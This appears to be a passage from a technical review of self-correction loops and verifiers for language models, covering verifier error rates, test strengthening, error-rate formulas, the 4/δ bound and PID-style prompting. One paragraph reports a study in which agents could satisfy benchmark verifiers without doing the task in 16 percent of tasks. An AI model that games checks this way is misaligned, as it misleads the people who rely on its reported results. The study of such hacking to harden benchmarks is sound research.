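To measure a verifier's error rates, a developer needs a fairly large sample of outputs whose correctness is known independently of the verifier. If a verifier accepts none of 100 wrong outputs, its actual false acceptance rate could still be about 3 percent (the upper end of a 95 percent confidence interval). With p = 0.05 and τ = 0.95, a rate of 3 percent would limit success to 62.5 percent.

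A new test for a software fix usually has to fail on the faulty program and pass on the official fix, but this check covers only two versions of the program. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) instead runs a test suite on several correct and several incorrect fixes for the same bug. This measures both kinds of error a suite can make, rejecting correct fixes and accepting incorrect ones.

Retesting can change results considerably. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, strengthened the tests for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bugs that people had reviewed. Their method has two stages:

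1. Software finds the lines of code that the official fix affects. A language model writes tests for any of those lines that the existing tests never run.
2. A language model writes variants of the official fix, some equivalent to it and some subtly wrong. If a wrong variant passes, the model adds a test that rejects it. If an equivalent variant fails, the model loosens the test responsible.

One Django task involved passing a database password to another program, which accepts only text. The original test used a text password. The new tests also used passwords of other types, such as numbers, and exposed 25 fixes that had passed the original test without converting the password to text.

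The 30 highest-ranked agents had produced 11,041 fixes that passed the original tests. The strengthened tests rejected 2,184 of them, or 19.8 percent. The leading agent fell to fifth place as its score dropped from 78.8 to 62.2 percent.

Some of those rejections may be wrong. Different programs can fix the same bug, and a new test may require a detail that only the official fix has, such as the exact wording of an error message. Step 2 is meant to prevent this, but it relies on a majority vote of three language models to decide which variants are equivalent, and the models can make the same mistakes. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), an audit of 33 studies, recommends treating a difference from the official fix as a reason to look more closely, and having someone check the stated requirement before calling the new fix wrong. In one study it cites,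 45 of 177 correct fixes were written differently from the developers' own.

Capable agents can also sometimes satisfy a verifier without doing the task. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) found that this was possible in 323 of 1,968 benchmark tasks (16 percent). When they change a verifier to prevent this, they have another model attempt the task honestly and keep the change only if the verifier still accepts a legitimate solution. For one benchmark, they saved computation by using a single reference solution for this check. The check missed a change that blocked a legitimate way of writing the program, because the reference solution was written differently. Rechecking a verifier therefore requires several different correct solutions, just as testing for false acceptance requires several different wrong ones.

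Wu, Feng and colleagues also recommend keeping some tests out of the loop. Once a loop has used a test to choose or revise its output, passing that test is weaker evidence that the output is correct, because the output may have been fitted to the test. The generator should see neither the reserved tests nor their results until the system has chosen its final output. Even a hidden test is not fully independent if the same model wrote both the test and the program.

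## Mathematical models of the loop

Control engineers can often prove, before building a loop, that it will settle at its target. The proof starts from an equation for how the system responds to a correction, such as how fast a room warms when the heater is on. Nobody has an equation for the text a language model will write after a given error message, so researchers model something simpler, such as whether the answer is right or how many checks it has passed. A theorem about this simpler system applies to a real loop only if the loop meets the theorem's assumptions, which experiments can test.

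### Right and wrong answers as two states

Liu and Meng reduce self-correction to two states, correct and incorrect. The error correction rate (ECR) is the share of wrong answers that a round of revision makes right. The error introduction rate (EIR) is the share of right answers that it makes wrong. If A is the share of right answers before the round, the share afterwards is

A × (1 − EIR) + (1 − A) × ECR.

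The first term counts the right answers that survive, and the second counts the repaired ones. Accuracy rises only if the round repairs more answers than it damages, so that (1 − A) × ECR is greater than A × EIR. Rearranged, the condition is

ECR / EIR > A / (1 − A).

Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 questions right, with an ECR of 10 percent and an EIR of 2 percent. One round of revision fixes 10 of the 100 wrong answers and breaks 18 of the 900 right ones, which leaves 892 right. Accuracy keeps falling, by less each round, toward ECR / (ECR + EIR), or 83.3 percent, where a round would fix as many answers as it breaks. If the model had started with 500 right answers, the first round would have raised that to 540, and accuracy would have kept rising toward 83.3 percent. With these rates, revision therefore helps a model that starts below 83.3 percent and harms one that starts above it. The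 previous section's rule for repairing a single draft is the same inequality, with the probability that the draft is correct in place of A.

For a single round, the formula must hold if the rates come from counting the changes in that round. Applying the same rates to later rounds turns it into a prediction. *When Does LLM Self-Correction Help?*, an earlier version of Liu and Meng's paper, defines both rates separately for each round, but the 83.3 percent limit requires them to stay constant.

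Yang, Zhang and colleagues had already derived an equivalent formula and tested that assumption in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025). They measured the rates in one round and used them to predict accuracy over five rounds. The predictions closely matched the measured accuracy across eight models and eight datasets. They also supplied Llama 3 8B's first answers, varying the share that were correct from 0 to 100 percent. On three datasets, the model's final accuracy was nearly the same regardless of the starting share, as the formula predicts.

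A short loop can still end far from the limit. The remaining distance is multiplied by 1 − ECR − EIR each round. On school math, this factor was 0.596 for Llama 3 8B and 0.955 for Qwen2.5 7B. After five rounds, Llama would cover 92 percent of the distance and Qwen only 21 percent.

The setup also suited the formula. Each prompt contained only the latest answer, so earlier attempts could not influence the next one. Accuracy often changed by only a few points, so the mix of unsolved questions changed little.

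### Measurements on newer models

Liu and Meng tested self-correction in seven models on two sets of math problems and one set of general multi-step reasoning questions. It raised accuracy by 3.4 points for o3-mini and 0.6 for Claude Opus 4.6, left o4-mini unchanged, and lowered accuracy for the other four, including GPT-5. The three models whose accuracy didn't fall had an EIR below 0.5 percent, a threshold Liu and Meng describe as a sharp boundary between helpful and harmful self-correction.

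The EIR limit in their formula varies with the model's accuracy. At an ECR of 10 percent, the EIR has to stay below 0.53 percent if accuracy is 95 percent, but only below 10 percent if accuracy is 50 percent. The 0.5 percent figure may therefore suit strong models on tests they mostly pass, but a developer with a harder task would need to calculate a new one.

A "verify-first" prompt, which has the model check its answer before revising it, provides better evidence for the formula because it changes one of the rates. It lowered GPT-4o-mini's EIR from 2 percent to zero and turned a loss of 6.2 points into a gain of 0.2. An EIR of 2 percent can cause a loss of at most 2 points per round, so at a constant rate the original loss must have built up over at least four rounds. The gain is tiny because lowering the EIR prevents new errors but does not correct existing ones. Liu and Meng suspect that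 raising the ECR requires training rather than a better prompt.

### How a gate changes the two rates

An external verifier affects both rates if the loop revises only the drafts it rejects. If α and β are again the chances that a revision fixes a wrong draft and damages a correct one, then

ECR = α × (share of wrong drafts that the verifier rejects)

EIR = β × (share of correct drafts that the verifier rejects).

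With a complete verifier, the EIR is zero, however destructive the revisions are. With a sound one, every wrong draft gets another revision. With both properties, accuracy after t rounds is

1 − (1 − A) × (1 − ECR)^t,

which cannot fall. In the earlier example, accuracy would rise from 90 to 91 percent in the first round and to 95.7 percent after eight. An unsound verifier releases some wrong drafts for good, which causes the ceiling described in the previous section.

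When models decide for themselves whether to revise an answer, they often fail to protect correct answers from being changed. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) found that models failed to recognize many of their correct answers and largely broke more answers than they fixed over repeated rounds.

The formula for a perfect gate also implies that a loop with any ECR above zero will eventually solve every task. Yang and colleagues report that accuracy approached 100 percent when they gave models a perfect verifier. But several of their datasets offer only two to five possible answers, so a loop that stops only at a correct answer is almost certain to find one. In Stechly and colleagues' graph coloring tests, 56 of 100 graphs were still unsolved after 25 attempts with a sound verifier.

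### The 4/δ theorem

*The 4/δ Bound* (Dantas, Cordeiro and colleagues, 2025) contains a similar result for software verification. It divides the work into four stages:

1. The language model writes the code.
2. The code compiles.
3. The system finds loop invariants, facts that stay true each time a loop in the program repeats.
4. A solver completes the proof.

Each attempt at a stage succeeds with probability δ, and after a failure the system tries the same stage again. Let m be the average number of attempts per stage. The system always makes one attempt, and with probability 1 − δ it is then back where it started, so

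m = 1 + (1 − δ) × m.

If each attempt passes its stage with probability δ, a stage takes m = 1/δ attempts on average. Four stages take 4/δ, or 8 if δ is 0.5. If δ is above zero, the system eventually passes all four stages with probability 1.

Both results follow from strong assumptions. The value of δ must be the same at every stage and stay constant regardless of earlier attempts. A change at a later stage must also never undo an earlier one, although in practice an edit meant to satisfy the solver can stop the program from compiling.

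Dantas and colleagues support the theorem with 90,000 trials, which they call "an extensive empirical campaign" in the abstract. For each of nine values of δ, a program drew four random numbers from the distribution that the theorem assumes, added them up, and repeated this 10,000 times. The trials used no language model or verifier and took about 0.10 seconds of processor time in total. At δ = 0.5, the average was 8.012 attempts. The trials confirm the arithmetic but are not evidence about real models, and Dantas and colleagues list tests with real models as future work.

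The trials expose an error in another part of the theorem, meant to help engineers set time limits. It states that the chance of needing more than k attempts is at most c × (1 − δ)^k, where c does not depend on k. For δ = 0.5, the paper's formula gives a c of at most 8, so at most about one run in 8,000 should need more than 16 attempts. But a run needs more than 16 whenever the first 16 include three successes or fewer, which happens in about one run in 94. The simulated 99th percentile of 17 attempts is consistent with this. An engineer who relied on the bound to set a limit of 16 attempts would therefore get far more timeouts than expected. No constant c can fix this, because the true probability also includes a factor that grows with k.

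Elsewhere, the paper gives the average as (4 − 3δ)/δ. For δ = 0.5, that would be 5 attempts, which contradicts both the theorem and the simulation.

Dantas and colleagues take typical values of δ, from 0.36 to 0.88, from earlier studies. One of these, 0.479, comes from a system that proved 47.9 percent of a set of theorems in a single attempt. This is a success rate across the whole set, so each theorem did not necessarily have a 47.9 percent chance of being proved. Some may have been almost certain to succeed and others almost certain to fail.

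### Why an average success rate misleads

Suppose a loop can never repair half of its tasks and repairs each of the others with probability 0.5 per round. The first round repairs 25 percent of all tasks. The table compares the results of later rounds with a prediction that assumes every unsolved task has a 25 percent chance of repair in every round.

| Rounds | Solved, predicted | Solved, actual | Unsolved tasks fixed in the latest round |
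|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| 2 | 43.8% | 37.5% | 16.7% |
| 4 | 68.4% | 46.9% | 5.6% |
| 8 | 90.0% | 49.8% | 0.4% |

After eight rounds, the prediction is 90 percent and the true figure is about 50 percent. The repair rate in the last column falls even though no task gets harder, because repaired tasks leave the loop and a growing share of those left are impossible.

Averaging δ across tasks also makes the 4/δ formula inaccurate. If δ is 0.9 for half the tasks and 0.1 for the rest, the average δ of 0.5 predicts 8 attempts per task, but the true average is about 22. If δ is zero for even one task, the loop never finishes that task, and the average number of attempts is infinite. Li and Li's theorems in outdated notation were tasks of this kind.

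Real loops show the same pattern as the table. *Asuka-Bench* (2026), a test of coding agents on 50 projects, reports the share of failed items that each round fixes. For every model, this share was lower in the third round than in the second.

*Verifier-First Evaluation of Agentic LLMs for Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* (2026) tested language models on writing programs that set up cloud servers, allowing four attempts per task. GPT-4o passed 83 percent of the tasks within two attempts and used all four attempts on 16 percent. If every attempt had the same chance of success, that chance would have to be 59 percent to match the first figure, and only 7 percent of tasks would reach a fourth attempt, rather than the observed 16 percent.

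Some tasks were hard to repair because the error message did not give the right name, as with Lean proofs that contained unknown names. For Qwen 7B, a smaller model, invented setting names caused 27 of the 69 failures that remained after repair.

The clearest evidence that tasks differ comes from *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures*, which tested GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on programming problems. A failed program was 36 times more likely to be repaired if another first attempt at the same problem had passed. The first repair accounted for 53 percent of the total gain in the share of tests passed. *CAPRI* (2026) found something similar with proofs in the Isabelle proof assistant. Repeated repair mainly made the model more consistent on tasks it could already repair, and the number of tasks it solved at least once rose only from 10 to 11 out of 12.

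The rates also depend on the generator. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2025) reports that weaker models corrected a larger share of their own errors than stronger ones did. This is probably because stronger models have already avoided the easy mistakes. Developers therefore cannot assume that switching to a stronger model will raise the ECR.

The chance of success can change between attempts, even on a single task. In Jiang and colleagues' word-count experiment, most failed runs returned to an earlier rejected draft. In *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures*, 38 percent of the runs that never recovered produced the same wrong program for ten attempts, and 49 percent did so when the prompt included the full history. *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026), a study of models that write formal descriptions of engineering systems, found that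 most of the errors that persisted did so because the model left the flagged code unchanged.

A theorem that assumes every attempt has a fresh chance of success does not describe runs that settle on a wrong draft. A developer can check whether a constant repair rate is a reasonable approximation by recording the rate separately for each round and looking for runs that have started to repeat.

### Whether the loop can reach the target at all

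In control theory, a target is reachable from a given starting point if some sequence of inputs leads to it. If a target is unreachable, no number of rounds will produce it. A system is controllable over a range of outputs if it can reach all of them from every starting point. *GENCTRL* (Cheng, Amo Alonso et al., 2026) applies these definitions to conversations with language and image models.

Nobody can try every possible prompt, so they sample. Suppose the outputs fall into N groups, such as texts of 1 to 10 characters, and the researchers run m random conversations. If a group has at least a probability p of appearing in each conversation, the chance of missing it every time is at most (1 − p)^m. The chance of missing at least one such group is then at most

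N × (1 − p)^m.

With N = 10 and p = 0.05, 104 conversations bring this below 5 percent. The researchers repeat the process from many starting points and keep only the outputs they reach from every one.

This guarantee holds without assumptions about how the model works, but it depends on the prompts in the sample. A target that never appears may still be reachable with a prompt the researchers rarely or never tried. Cheng and colleagues state that the guarantee does not carry over to a different choice of prompts, starting points or measurements.

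In their main test, a classifier scored the formality of a text from 0 to 1. After each attempt, the model received the requested score and the actual one, for up to five turns. The test used 61 opening messages and 204 conversations from each. None of the three models, which had 3 to 4 billion parameters, could produce the full range of scores from a plain request. When the first prompt included five examples, Qwen3 4B and Gemma 3 4B covered the full range by the fifth turn, and SmolLM3 3B covered 57 percent of it. The scores often overshot the target despite the precise feedback.

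The results varied widely between tasks. Gemma 3 4B almost always produced text of the requested length when asked for 1 to 10 characters, but it was much less accurate on formality. When Cheng and colleagues asked image models for 0 to 20 objects, the best model was typically off by about 3.5.

Asking for a score may also fail to produce it, even when the model can reach it. Zhou and colleagues' system, for example, sometimes had to request more words than its target. A designer can use controllability to judge whether a loop could succeed, but not to choose the next message or predict how many rounds it will take.

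### Proportional-integral-derivative control of prompts

Many industrial controllers calculate their next input from three terms:

input = Kp × (current error) + Ki × (sum of past errors) + Kd × (rate of change of the error).

In PID control, the proportional term responds to the current error. The integral term grows while an error persists, and the derivative term can reduce overshoot by reacting to how fast the error is changing. The constants Kp, Ki and Kd set the weight of each term.

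In *Linear Feedback Control Systems for Iterative Prompt Optimization in Large Language Models*, Karn (2025) proposes applying linear feedback control to prompts. The central equation adds the controller's output to the prompt, but the output is a number and the prompt is text, so the sum is undefined. Other equations add the same number to individual tokens and to their positions. In the worked example, "adding" means writing an extra instruction.

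In the paper's example, a chip design uses 70 percent of one resource, and the target is 60 percent. The error is −10 points and the proportional gain Kp is 0.6, so the next prompt requests a 6 percent reduction. The paper then supposes, without running a model, that usage might fall to 65 percent. The next request is for 3 percent, which equals the proportional term alone (0.6 × 5). The integral term should have added to the request by then, but the example omits it.

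Karn reports no experiment and no proof of stability, and leaves the evaluation to a later publication. Without the PID vocabulary, Karn's advice is to tell the model the size and direction of its error. Both Zhou and colleagues and Luo and colleagues do this.

The three terms could be useful if a model responded predictably to requests of different sizes. Qwen3 30B-A3B typically left a text unchanged when asked to add up to 20 words. An integral term would enlarge the request after each failure, which might eventually get the model to add words. It could also cause a large overshoot, and Karn's paper offers no way to predict which would happen.

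PID control makes more mathematical sense inside the model, where the quantities are lists of numbers that can be added. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* shows that popular methods for pushing a model's hidden states in a chosen direction amount to proportional control. It then adds the integral and derivative terms and connects the method to classical results on stability. Those results apply to hidden states, so like barrier functions, they do not guarantee that the finished text meets a constraint.

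### What CyberCorrect measures

CyberCorrect, the self-correcting system from the first section, has a working implementation. Wu and colleagues combine the model's judgments of its own answer into an error score:

s = 0.4 × (disagreement among five answers) + 0.35 × (1 − lowest confidence in any step) + 0.25 × (1 if the model finds an invalid step, otherwise 0).

In one example, a shop takes 20 percent off a price and then another 15 percent off the reduced price. The model gave the total discount as 35 percent. Only three of the five answers matched, the lowest confidence was 35 out of 100, and the model flagged a step, so s was 0.16 + 0.23 + 0.25 = 0.64. Any score above 0.3 triggers a correction, so the software sent the model a message that the second discount applies to the reduced price. The model then gave the right answer, 32 percent.

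If all five answers had been 35 percent, with a confidence of 90 and no flagged step, s would have been 0.035 and the software would have detected nothing to correct. The loop reduces the model's uncertainty about its answer, which is useful only when that uncertainty corresponds to real errors.

The paper's control terms refer to this score or to changes in the answer:

| Term | Usual meaning in control engineering | Measurement in CyberCorrect |
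|---|---|---|
| Convergence | The output settles, ideally at the target | The score changes by less than 0.05 between rounds |
| Overshoot | The output goes past the target | The score rises by more than 0.1 |
| Oscillation | The output swings back and forth | The answer changes and then changes back |

CyberCorrect counts a wrong answer as converged if it gets the same score twice. The paper contains no theorem about convergence to a correct answer, and the loop always ends only because it has a limit of three rounds. Wu and colleagues compare their rollback rule, which restores the previous draft when the score rises, to a safeguard for the integral term in PID controllers, although CyberCorrect has no integral term.

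The accuracy results do not depend on the vocabulary. On 440 reasoning tasks, CyberCorrect with GPT-4 scored 79.8 percent, compared with 58.4 percent without correction and 73.6 percent for the best competing method. Accuracy fell to 77.1 percent without rollback and to 76.7 percent without the component that decides when to stop. GPT-4 also generated the tasks, although two people checked them. On the public MATH benchmark, CyberCorrect had a smaller lead over the best competing method, scoring 59.6 percent against 56.4 percent.

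The evidence on overshoot is weaker. The paper describes overshoot as a correction that makes an answer worse and reports that CyberCorrect reduced it from 13.9 to 8.2 percent, but these figures count increases in the model's own error score. All 440 tasks come with correct answers, so the researchers could have counted how often a right answer became wrong, which is the EIR in the two-state model.
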